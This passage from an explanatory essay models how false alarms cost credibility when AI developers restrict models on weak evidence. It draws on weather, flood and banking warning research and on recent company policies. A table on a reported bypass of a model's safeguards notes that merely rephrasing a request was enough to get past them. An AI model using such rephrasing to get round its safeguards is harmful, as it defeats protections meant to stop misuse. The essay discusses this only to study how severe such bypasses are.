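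### How to measure the effect

Karnofsky makes a prediction based on his experience, and Jones gives an impression of the public mood. Neither cites a poll or experiment that measures whether earlier AI restrictions have made people less likely to believe later warnings, so the claim that they have is still a guess.

An ordinary poll would not show whether early restrictions made later warnings less credible. If 60% of people said they distrusted AI companies' warnings, they might have noticed false alarms, suspected a sales pitch or disliked the companies for other reasons. As in the tornado surveys, many people may not know how earlier warnings turned out. Probably few customers have heard of the precaution on Opus 4, let alone the laboratory trial that followed it.

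An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people the same new warning after different histories:

| Reason for doubt | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Weak case | Strong or weak test results in the new warning |
| Cry-wolf effect | An earlier restriction by the same company that ended in a benign finding, or no earlier restriction |
| Lemoine effect | An earlier benign finding about the same danger at another company, or about an unrelated danger |
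| Suspicion of motive | A warner who would gain from being believed, or one who would lose money |

Researchers could also vary whether the earlier restriction was a filter or a full shutdown, and whether the company stated a probability at the time. They should ask what people would do as well as what they believe, since the two differed in the research on tornadoes and hurricanes. The few officials who can order a shutdown would be the hardest to study. Researchers might have to compare these officials' real decisions over several years, including decisions not to act on a warning.

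## How does the evidence threshold change when credibility has a price?

Nobody has measured how much credibility is lost when an AI restriction targets a danger that turns out not to exist. But we can still use the threshold rule to calculate how large that loss would have to be to change a decision.

### The cost of a false alarm

Let $k$ be the credibility cost of a false alarm, the expected loss from weaker responses to later warnings. The company pays it only if the danger is absent, which has probability $1-p$. Doing nothing still costs $pL$ on average. Restricting the system costs $c$, lets through $p(1-e)L$ of the loss and adds an average of $(1-p)k$. Restricting is better when

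$$c + p(1-e)L + (1-p)k < pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+k}{eL+k}$$

The medical version of the rule gives the same answer. The harm of a needless restriction is now $c+k$, and the net benefit of a justified one is still $eL-c$.

Under the earlier rule, any suspicion at all justified a restriction that cost nothing. Now, when $c$ is zero, the threshold falls only to

$$\frac{k}{eL+k}$$

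This is a floor. As long as false alarms cost some credibility, even a free restriction needs some evidence.

Putting a number on $k$ takes three guesses: how likely the company is to need a grave warning later, how much that warning would be worth if people heeded it, and how far one false alarm lowers the chance that they will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will later have to persuade others to accept a full shutdown. In the earlier example a shutdown prevented 950 units of loss and cost 100, so a heeded warning is worth 850. If a false alarm now lowers the chance of people heeding it by one percentage point, then

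$$k = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 850 = 0.85$$

The table applies the formula to switching off code execution, which loses 2 units and prevents a loss of 400. The values are illustrative, not estimates.

| Fall in the chance that people heed the later warning | $k$ | Threshold for the switch-off | Floor for a free restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1 point | 0.85 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
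| 10 points | 8.5 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 30 points | 25.5 | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The company's 5% suspicion still justifies the switch-off unless one false alarm lowers the chance by more than about 22 points. The tornado surveys suggest a far smaller effect, although they did not measure the effect of a single alarm. If no outsider notices the restriction, $k$ is close to zero and the old threshold of 0.5% applies.

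Credibility affects the shutdown decision much less. With $k$ at 8.5, the threshold at which a shutdown beats doing nothing rises only from 10.5% to 11.3%. The switch-off's threshold rises from about one twenty-first of the shutdown's to nearly a quarter. A cheap measure therefore loses much of its advantage if a false alarm damages credibility equally in both cases, though a needless shutdown would probably do more damage because more people would notice it. Pinker's (2007) *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* models a similar choice for governments, between cheap warnings that false alarms weaken and expensive guards who can protect only particular places.

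The size of the possible loss also matters less once credibility is counted. If $L$ is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the original threshold for the switch-off falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. But a later warning about a danger that large would be worth 9,400 instead of 850, so a ten-point fall in the chance that people heed it lowers its expected value by 940. The threshold is then 2.3%, only slightly below the 2.6% in the table. If a false alarm makes people less likely to heed a later warning about an equally large catastrophe, a larger possible loss does little to justify acting on weaker evidence.

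### The cost of a miss

A company that leaves a dangerous function on may also lose credibility when people find out. Let $m$ be the expected cost of this, again through weaker responses to later warnings. Doing nothing now costs $p(L+m)$ on average, and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{c+k}{eL+k+m}$$

The miss term pulls the threshold down and the false-alarm term pushes it up. They cancel when the result equals the original $c/eL$, so $m$ outweighs $k$ if

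$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{eL-c}{c}$$

For the switch-off, the right-hand side is 398/2, or 199. The two effects together lower the threshold below 0.5% only if a miss reduces credibility more than 199 times as much as a false alarm does. The ratio is so high because, among systems with a 0.5% probability of danger, 199 are harmless for each dangerous one.

In this example, a miss can't do that much harm unless false alarms do almost none. The later warning has a 10% chance of being necessary and is worth 850 units, so the company's expected loss from losing all credibility is at most 85 units. For $m$ to win, $k$ would have to be below 0.43 units, or about half a percentage point of credibility.

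A miss also damages credibility only if people learn about it. The earlier figure for $L$ was based on the assumption that attackers would use only one in twenty dangerous models. If nobody learns about the other nineteen, $m$ would average only 4.25, even if the one attack destroyed all of the company's credibility.

Misses count for more when the measure is expensive. For a shutdown, $m$ needs to be only 8.5 times as large as $k$, because a company that shuts models down at a 10.5% probability of danger raises far fewer false alarms for each real danger. So the argument that silence would ruin a company's reputation supports expensive measures on fairly strong evidence better than it supports cheap ones on weak evidence.

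The formula counts all of $m$ as protected because it assumes that a company that acted keeps its reputation even if an attack happens anyway. But the switch-off lets 60% of the loss through. If people also blame the company for attacks that happen despite the switch-off, it protects only 40% of $m$.

### Models of weather and flood warnings

Roulston and Smith found that low tolerance of false alarms can raise the best threshold for a weather warning far above the ratio of cost to loss. In their model, false alarms reduce the share of people who respond to any warning, including the current one. In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share who respond equals the forecaster's threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 30% or above, 30% of people respond.

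Almost everyone then ignores a forecaster who warns at every hint of a storm. The public obeys one who waits for near certainty, but that forecaster misses most storms. When precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%. Warnings at that threshold prevent about 38% of losses, compared with about 10% at a threshold of 10% and 17% at 90%.

The British weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high under the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that low tolerance of false alarms might justify it. The closeness of their figure to the weather service's is weak evidence for this, because Roulston and Smith chose the link between threshold and response for its simplicity.

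Their more general version varies how common confident forecasts are and how forgiving the public is. Where precautions cost 1% of the possible loss, a higher threshold helped most when confident forecasts were common and people were fairly forgiving. In that case, the best threshold was about 30% instead of 1%. Under their formula, raising the threshold to that level increases the share of people who respond from about 40% to 79% and cuts average costs by more than half.

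But when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold saved less than 5%. Such people respond only to nearly certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give. AI developers may be in this position. If they rarely obtain strong evidence of danger, they will seldom get to use the credibility they protect by keeping quiet about weak evidence.

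The model fits a public warning better than a restriction. A forecaster needs people to respond, but the invented company can switch off code execution whether or not anyone believes it. The company's false alarm can weaken only those later warnings that depend on other people's cooperation, so the very high thresholds in Roulston and Smith's paper do not apply to its restriction.

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of river levels and flood warnings. How well people prepared after a warning depended equally on their trust in the warnings and their memory of past floods, which faded by half in 25 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose by 0.1 after each correct warning and fell by 0.1 after each false alarm or missed flood.

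When Sawada and colleagues left trust out of their model and assumed that precautions cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at almost any probability of flooding. When they included trust, the best threshold was well above zero, even though precautions still cost nothing. They attribute this to an "implicit cost" of false alarms, which works like the floor in the formula above but comes from the simulated floods and warnings.

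They also tried making false alarms eight times as damaging to trust as misses, and the reverse. The best threshold was higher when false alarms did more damage, and the choice mattered most when forecasts were accurate. The best threshold never moved far from the range where the forecasts performed best, so a forecaster with a poor test should improve the test before worrying about the public's tolerance.

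Trust mattered more in a simulated society with high flood defences. Floods there were rare, so people had little experience to guide them and forecasters had few chances to show they were right. A public that has never lived through a serious AI disaster is more like this society than like one that floods every few years.

Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that empirical data do not fully support their description of trust, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather disasters. Their model may explain the dispute, because total losses change very little when the threshold moves slightly away from its best value. If weather services already warn at about the right level, surveys that compare regions will show only a faint effect, even if false alarms do damage trust. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious or too bold also adds little to total losses.

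### Penalties that encourage useless warnings

The people who decide whether to warn may face a very different $k$ and $m$ from society's. American banks have to report transactions that look like money laundering. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but do not punish it for reporting an innocent customer. For the bank, $k$ is therefore zero and $m$ is the expected fine.

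Suppose a report costs the bank $100 in staff time, the fine for a missed case is $10 million, and investigators have a 1% chance of uncovering a crime that the bank didn't report. The bank should then report any transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of being criminal:

$$\frac{100}{0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

Doubling the fine halves the threshold. In the model in Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006; journal version 2011), the government sees whether a bank has filed a report but not how suspicious the bank was. Moderate fines make banks look for crime and report the suspicious cases. Excessive fines make them report everything, so investigators learn no more than they would from no reports at all. As fines grow, prosecutions rise and then fall back to where they started.

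American figures are consistent with this. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose steeply. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But investigators may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and a national trend can't isolate the effect of fines. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure to report can therefore produce useful reports, and Takáts's model also predicts that moderate pressure helps.

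Takáts proposes lower fines, or a small fee for each report so that needless reports cost the bank money. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because investigators will search harder and so be more likely to uncover a case the bank missed.

Casper and colleagues argued that requiring AI developers to report on their systems has little downside beyond unnecessary paperwork. The banking example is a partial objection. If a law fined developers heavily for failing to report dangers but did not penalize needless reports, the needless reports could bury the few that deserved attention.

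Each needless report also makes other banks' reports less useful, and a bank has no reason to take this into account. AI companies may have the same problem if the public doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a false alarm does 8.5 units of damage to the credibility of AI warnings in general, but the company that raised it bears only 2 of those units. The company will use a threshold of about 1% for restricting its model, but would use 2.6% if it counted the damage to everyone.

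Individuals often face the opposite incentive. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large dangers because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. They were more reluctant when nobody else was warning or when there was little objective evidence. An employee who warns bears most of $k$ herself, but everyone would share the benefit of a correct warning, so her threshold may be far too high even while her company's is too low.

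### When the responder needs more evidence than the warner

The shepherd in the earlier example has a cost-to-loss ratio of 1:100, so he shouts once the chance of a wolf reaches 1%. His neighbours' ratio is 1:10, so they stay at home when the chance is below 10%. Roulston and Smith also get 1:10 for the villagers in the fable, by comparing an hour's work for six people, worth $60 in total, with three sheep worth $600.

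Suppose the shepherd has 100 suspicions in one season. In 90, the chance of a wolf is 2%, and in the other ten it is 50%. All 100 are above his own threshold. But his shout sounds the same each time, so the neighbours have to decide whether to come based on how often he has been right. The table gives their gain in mornings of work. Coming out takes one morning, and driving off a wolf is worth ten to them.

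| When the shepherd shouts | Shouts | Wolves | Share true | Wolves driven off | Neighbours' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every suspicion | 100 | 6.8 | 6.8% | 0, because nobody comes | 0 |
| Only at 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 40 |
| At 50%, plus 50 of the weak suspicions | 60 | 6 | 10% | 6, if the neighbours still come | 0 |

If the shepherd follows his own threshold, only 6.8% of his shouts are true. His neighbours then stay at home even when there is a 50% chance of a wolf, and he loses more sheep than if he had ignored the weak suspicions. He therefore has a reason to raise his threshold even if he doesn't care about his neighbours' time.

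He also has a reason not to raise it all the way to theirs. He can add up to 50 weak suspicions to the ten strong ones before the share of true shouts falls below one in ten. Adding all 50 drives off one more wolf on average, but it leaves the neighbours with no net gain from his warnings. If they notice, they may distrust him even though he has never invented a wolf.

Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, study an expert who is tempted to exaggerate in this way and faces an adversary who can delay an attack. Delays produce more false alarms and more fatigue, but they also make the expert more careful about exaggerating. The expert and the decision-maker can both end up better off. Their model has some bearing on AI misuse, since a hacker can also wait until a company lifts a restriction.

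A laboratory and a government can differ in the same way. Suppose the laboratory asks for an order making every developer switch off code execution. The order would cost the industry 40 units and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of 400, so an official who counts the whole cost needs a 10% chance of danger to issue it. The laboratory counts only its own lost business and the effort of making its case, together 4 units. If it cares about the loss as much as the official does, it will ask for the order at a 1% chance.

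At a 5% chance of danger, it is sensible for the laboratory to ask and for the official to refuse. If the laboratory keeps sending such requests, the official may stop reading them closely, and a later request based on a 50% chance of danger could go unread. The laboratory can still restrict its own model at 5%, because that needs nobody else's agreement, but its requests to others have to meet the higher standard.

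The laboratory might instead wait until its evidence reaches 10%, but the harm could occur before then. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, examines this choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a decision-maker at once or wait to learn more.

In the suspension of Claude Fable 5, the government and the laboratory swapped roles, with the government giving the warning and Anthropic receiving it. The government's order was binding whether or not Anthropic believed the warning. But the government may still need Anthropic's willing help in a later emergency, and the quarrel could make that help harder to get.

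### Where the formula fails

The formula treats $k$ as a fixed loss of credibility for each false alarm, which is reasonable for a company deciding on one restriction but not for a regulator deciding on hundreds. With $k$ at 8.5, the regulator in the earlier example would raise its cut-off score from 0.65 to 1.48. It would restrict 69 harmless systems instead of 255, and catch seven of the ten dangerous ones instead of nine. Its total costs and losses, excluding credibility, would rise by about 470 units. If all of its credibility is worth 85 units, as the company's was, that increase is far larger than any loss of credibility it could prevent. Anyone who makes many restrictions should compare whole policies and count the loss of credibility only once.

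Each new false alarm may also do less damage as credibility runs out. If each one removes a tenth of the remaining chance that people heed a warning, $k$ falls from 8.5 to about 3 after ten false alarms, and the threshold falls from 2.6% to 1.2%. Or people may forgive one mistake and lose patience at the third, in which case $k$ rises before it falls.

In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) modelled a public agency that cares about its reputation for accurate information. In their model, an agency with a very poor reputation plays down threats, one with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates them, and only one with a moderate reputation reports everything it knows. The formula can't capture this because it assumes that the company's warnings match its beliefs.

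Several restrictions can also rest on the same evidence. Suppose the company restricts ten versions of its model because of one test, and the test turns out to be flawed. If people count this as one mistake, and it lowers their chance of heeding a warning by ten points, the threshold for restricting all ten is about 0.7%. If they count ten mistakes, the threshold stays at 2.6%. Counting one mistake is fairer. In the earlier example, twenty unrelated benign findings lowered the customer's confidence from 50% to 26%, but twenty that came from one error should lower it only to about 49%.

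People may also be disappointed by warnings that were justified. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, point out that a warning can make terrorists postpone an attack, and the public may then mistake it for a false alarm. If every restriction causes a credibility loss of $k$, whether or not the danger was real, the threshold becomes $(c+k)/eL$. In the example, this raises the threshold only slightly, from 2.57% to 2.63%, because most restrictions at such low probabilities are false alarms anyway.

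A more serious problem is that people can judge a company's reasons as well as the outcome. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from a warnings research centre at University College London, Mackie (2023) says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. If so, $k$ depends on what people believed the company was claiming, and it should be small for customers who heard the 5% estimate. Yet the formula raises the threshold most for the weak suspicions behind cheap restrictions, where a well-informed audience should blame the company least.

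Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how much the wording matters. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Different groups saw the probability of the loss, advice on what to do, both, or neither. Advice alone was better at keeping students to the choice that was usually right, while probabilities alone were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Advice to depart from it sounded certain, so it lost more influence when it proved wrong. Showing both kept most of the benefits of each.

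The students faced a loss in about half of the rounds and saw the result immediately, so the experiment differs greatly from situations where dangers are rare and findings take months. Bolton and Katok also ran a follow-up in which they explained to students how the probabilities had led to the advice. They found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probabilities themselves.

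## How can a restriction be imposed early without weakening later warnings?

Students in Bolton and Katok's study lost less faith in advice when they could also see the probability behind it. A company that restricts an AI system on weak evidence can likewise share its probability estimate, because the damage from a false alarm depends on what people thought the restriction meant. In the earlier example, a customer who had heard the company's 5% estimate lost far less confidence in the company after a benign finding than one who had not.

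### Stating the probability

In Bolton and Katok's published estimates, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would follow advice to depart from their usual choice. The odds fell by about 9% when students saw only the advice, and by about 5% when they could see the probability. When departing from their usual choice was best, students given only probabilities did so 88–94% of the time, compared with 62–68% for students given only advice.

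A forecaster who worries about false alarms could instead issue fewer warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared the two remedies, and LeClerc's (2014) thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, contains the full figures. Students played a road company manager deciding whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

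A computer aid advised most of the students. For some groups it recommended salt once the chance of frost reached 10%, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Some groups also saw the chance of frost. The analysis covered 354 students, and the table shows the average expected cost of their choices per night.

| Aid recommends salt at | False alarms / recommendations | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Cost with advice alone | Cost with advice and probability |
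|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. It barely changed the false-alarm ratio, because even when a 30% forecast is accurate, no freeze follows seven times in ten. The aid also missed four more freezing nights. Showing students the probability as well, with the threshold at 20%, saved $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but the rise was not quite statistically significant.

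The experiment also produced a cry-wolf effect. Students followed the aid less and made worse decisions when it recommended salt at 10% than at 20%. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

None of the groups did very well. Students with advice alone would have saved money by ignoring it and salting every night, at $1,000 a night. Following the best advice exactly would have cost $920. The students also faced frost on almost a third of the nights and learned the result each time, so the experiment is only a loose guide to rare dangers that take months to investigate.

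Stating a low probability can also make people too relaxed. In related experiments, LeClerc found that when the chance of frost was about 17–23% and salting was still worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A customer who hears "5%" may likewise decide there is nothing to worry about. This matters mainly when the company needs other people to act and can't simply switch off a function itself.

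One option is to say how unusual the danger is. LeClerc told some students how the odds compared with a typical winter night, for example that "the odds are 6 times greater." On ordinary nights, these students made worse decisions than those who saw plain probabilities. It is probably safer to give the comparison alongside the probability, so a company might say that the chance of danger is about 5%, compared with about 1% for its previous model.

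A company could also state a false probability, such as 5% every time, to protect itself from blame. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes would expose this only slowly, but OpenAI's "cannot rule out" can't be checked this way because it gives no probability.

### Grading the alarm

Someone who uses only one kind of alarm leaves out most of what they know about the danger. The regulator in the earlier example restricts 264 systems, of which about 3% are dangerous. If it marked the 17 systems with the highest test scores as urgent, about a quarter of those would be dangerous, compared with about 2% of the other 247. Grading the warnings this way requires no new tests and lets officials respond to the urgent cases without treating every case as urgent.

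Graded warnings would help the shepherd too. If he had one call for a 50% chance of a wolf and another for a 2% chance, his neighbours could come out for the first and stay at home for the second. But he would still be tempted to use the strong call for some weak suspicions, because that would save a few more sheep. A graded system lasts only if something stops the person raising the alarm from exaggerating.

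People also have to understand the grades. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecasts. Some students saw the American weather service's two grades, a "watch" when a tornado is possible and a "warning" when one is imminent. Others saw a green, yellow or orange bar, a percentage, a range of percentages, or a range with a coloured bar.

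Students who saw percentages or ranges understood the danger best. When the true chance of a tornado was 25–40%, students who saw only an orange bar overestimated it by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for those who saw a "warning" and 18 for those who saw a percentage. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the colours, since students were told only that warmer colours meant a higher chance, not what figures they represented. But adding colour to a range also made overestimation worse, even though students could see the figures. Students trusted the coloured forecasts least.

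Colours also made students confuse how likely a tornado was with how bad it would be. The students knew that all the storms had the same wind speed, but those who saw colours still tended to expect more damage when a tornado was more likely. This link was weaker among students who saw percentages. Gulacsik and colleagues also found that ranges worked about as well as single percentages, so a company that can't distinguish a 4% chance from a 6% one could give a range.

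Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study of wildfire forecasts in which colours led to better decisions under time pressure, while simple text led to better decisions otherwise. Security staff sorting through thousands of flags may therefore benefit from colours that would mislead the public.

From 2002 to 2011, the American government warned the public about terrorism with a colour scale that rose from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. In a study that Gulacsik and colleagues cite, 57.8% of participants put the colours in an order that conflicted with the official one. The government never lowered the national level to green or blue, so it told the public for nine years that the danger was at least "elevated". People learn very little from an alert that never ends, even if each decision to keep it in place was reasonable. The alerts that replaced the colours described specific threats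 and expired on a set date.

AI companies' risk labels can lead people to confuse how bad a risk is with how likely it is. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" labels describe what a model can do. When the company says it can't rule out "Critical", the public hears the most alarming word on the scale but doesn't learn how likely the model is to have reached that level. Companies that use such labels should state that probability separately.

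### Explaining a false alarm

Several false alarms that came from a single flawed test should damage customers' confidence much less than several unrelated mistakes. But customers can't tell the difference unless the company explains the flaw, and they also need to know whether the company has fixed the test.

There is little direct evidence that such explanations work. According to a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source, but the note is only a short summary. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, an explanation was a poor substitute for the probabilities. But people received it before the errors, so the experiment does not show how they would react to one afterwards.

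If a company first mentions its 5% estimate after the danger has failed to appear, people may reasonably suspect an excuse. Its explanation is more believable if it can point to the estimate in the original notice.

A vague explanation for lifting a restriction protects the person who gives it but doesn't help the public judge the next restriction. When the US government lifted its order against Claude Fable 5, it referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which left unclear whether the order had been a mistake.

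However, a company that publishes every benign finding will make its customers more aware of its mistakes. Few people in the tornado surveys knew how often warnings were false, partly because nobody announces a false alarm. Publishing may still be worthwhile when customers have already noticed the restriction, since they will wonder what happened anyway. For a minor restriction, a line in a regular report is probably enough.

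### Provisional restrictions in practice

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It also said that acting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. That reason would hold even if the model proved harmless, so the precaution would then look more like practice than a false alarm.

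The condition for lifting the protections was much weaker. Anthropic said it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed its danger threshold. It set no date for deciding and did not say what would happen if the evidence stayed unclear, which is roughly how the laboratory trial of 2025 turned out.

A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to maintaining or improving these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Keeping them may well be right, since newer models are more capable and the filter is fairly cheap. But customers who expected a temporary measure never got a decision on the original suspicion. A developer can avoid this by announcing when a provisional measure becomes permanent and explaining why.

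Anthropic has also used a low-burden measure that does not depend on suspicion. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to publish a report on the danger of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report can't easily become a false alarm, because publishing it implies only that the model is more capable than an earlier one. A restriction that applied automatically to every new model for its first month would have the same advantage.

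### Agreeing on severity in advance

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious a bypass of its safeguards has to be before anyone should act. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column of the table applies these criteria to the bypass that Amazon reported. This is a rough, unofficial assessment based on public accounts.

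| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high, since rephrasing a request was enough |
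| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Low at first, higher after press reports |

A shared scale could have made officials say in June which scores they disputed. The question of whether weaker models could do the same might also have come up before the order instead of two weeks after it.

The proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could decide the outcome. A bypass that gives attackers nothing they lack does no extra harm, however easily they can find and use it, but averaging two low scores and two high ones would make Amazon's bypass look moderately serious. The threshold rule suggests multiplying the scores instead. Capability gain and breadth affect the size of the loss, while ease and discoverability affect its likelihood, so a score near zero in either pair should keep the combined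 score low.

The scale is also less useful when a severe bypass is only suspected. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe bypasses, but only "upon confirmation of severity". An official who has to decide before anyone has run the tests needs an estimate of how likely each score is. Developers who score bypasses of their own models also have an incentive to score them low. Anthropic called the proposal a work in progress. How much the scale adds to credibility depends on whether other companies and governments agree to use it before the next dispute.

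### Regular reports

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of concluding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

When a company publishes reports on a regular schedule, bad news causes less alarm because people don't take the release of a report as a sign of danger. The reports also cover models the company tested and left unrestricted, which customers seldom hear about otherwise. A count of the suspicions the company examined and dropped would show that it doesn't restrict everything it worries about.

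Anthropic has to reconsider some past decisions in its reports, including whether using certain models internally still looks reasonable given new information. The policy's list of decisions to revisit omits restrictions that proved unnecessary. Adding them would take little effort and would require the company to tell people how its precautions turned out.

The public also has to believe the reports. Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material, and usually gives a brief reason. Its policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that can automate much of AI research and also leaves out important information. A trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their disagreements. When a report describes light restrictions based on today's weaker evidence,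 readers may often have to rely on the company's own account.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date requires someone to decide again whether to keep a restriction, while an expiry date ends the restriction unless someone renews it. The better choice depends on what happens if everyone forgets. With the earlier figures and a 5% probability of danger, the company would lose an average of 18 units a year if the code-execution restriction lapsed by accident, and 52.5 units if a shutdown stayed in place by accident. So a cheap restriction should usually continue until someone reviews it, and a shutdown should usually expire.

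An expiry date can hurt credibility, because people may take the end of a restriction as proof that the danger was imaginary, even if it ended only because a month had passed. The company should state in the notice what it will conclude if the tests are still unclear by the expiry date.

Deadlines can also produce poor tests. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. It missed one deadline by three days, then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. The delay did little harm, and the company said the extra time had improved the tests. But a deadline gives less protection than it appears to if the company that set it can extend it. A company could promise to publish its best estimate on the original date even if the tests are unfinished.

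A company needs less evidence to keep a public restriction than to impose one. If a false alarm would make people ten percentage points less likely to heed a later warning, the company should switch off code execution only when the probability of danger is above 2.6%. Once it has done so, it will lose that credibility if the danger turns out not to be real, whether it lifts the restriction today or next month. It can therefore ignore that loss when deciding how long to keep the restriction, which is worth keeping until the probability falls below the original 0.5% threshold. This assumes that a false alarm doesn't damage credibility more when the restriction lasts longer.

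The test therefore has to be good enough that passing it justifies lifting the restriction. Lowering the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 0.5% requires a test that a dangerous model would pass less than about one time in ten, even if a harmless model always passes. If the planned test is weaker than that, the company's promised review can't end in a clear decision.

### Quiet and public restrictions

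The simplest way to avoid a public false alarm is to impose the restriction without telling anyone. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems makes theft harder without disturbing customers, and few people would feel misled if no theft were ever attempted. When a restriction would not damage the company's credibility, the company can return to the lower threshold and act on weaker evidence.

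Hiding a restriction damages a company's credibility if customers discover it. Suppose that a public false alarm lowers the chance that people heed a later warning by ten points, while getting caught hiding a restriction lowers it by 30 points, whether or not the danger was real. At a 5% probability of danger, the expected loss of credibility is about 8.1 units for a public restriction and 25.5 units for a secret one that customers discover. Secrecy then does less expected damage only if the chance of discovery is below about 32%. A company could keep a limit on its own data traffic secret, but 300 customers would notice a missing function within hours.

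Outsiders also can't check secret restrictions. A company could use "safety" as an excuse to give competitors a worse product, or rely on a filter that hardly works. Other companies whose systems have the same flaw get no warning. And if the suspicion proves correct, the company gains no credibility, because nobody outside learns that it acted early.

A public notice that gives detailed reasons for a restriction can teach attackers what to try. A company can instead announce that the restriction exists and give the technical details only to people who can check them. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic said it would notify the relevant officials of significant bypasses and share its new safeguards so that the officials could test them independently. If a restriction affects a few known customers, a direct message to them may be enough at first, as in some product recalls, and the company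 can publish an account once the danger has passed.

A reasonable rule is for a company to keep a measure quiet only if it takes nothing noticeable away from users, and to let someone outside the company inspect it. If users lose something, the company should tell them.

### A worked notice

The company in the invented case has to be public about switching off code execution. Its notice should give a probability, because "as a precaution" could mean almost anything, and admit that the restriction may well prove unnecessary. The condition for lifting it should be a result that outsiders can recognise, since the company could adjust its own estimate to suit itself. This notice also names a date for the result and says what will happen if it is unclear:

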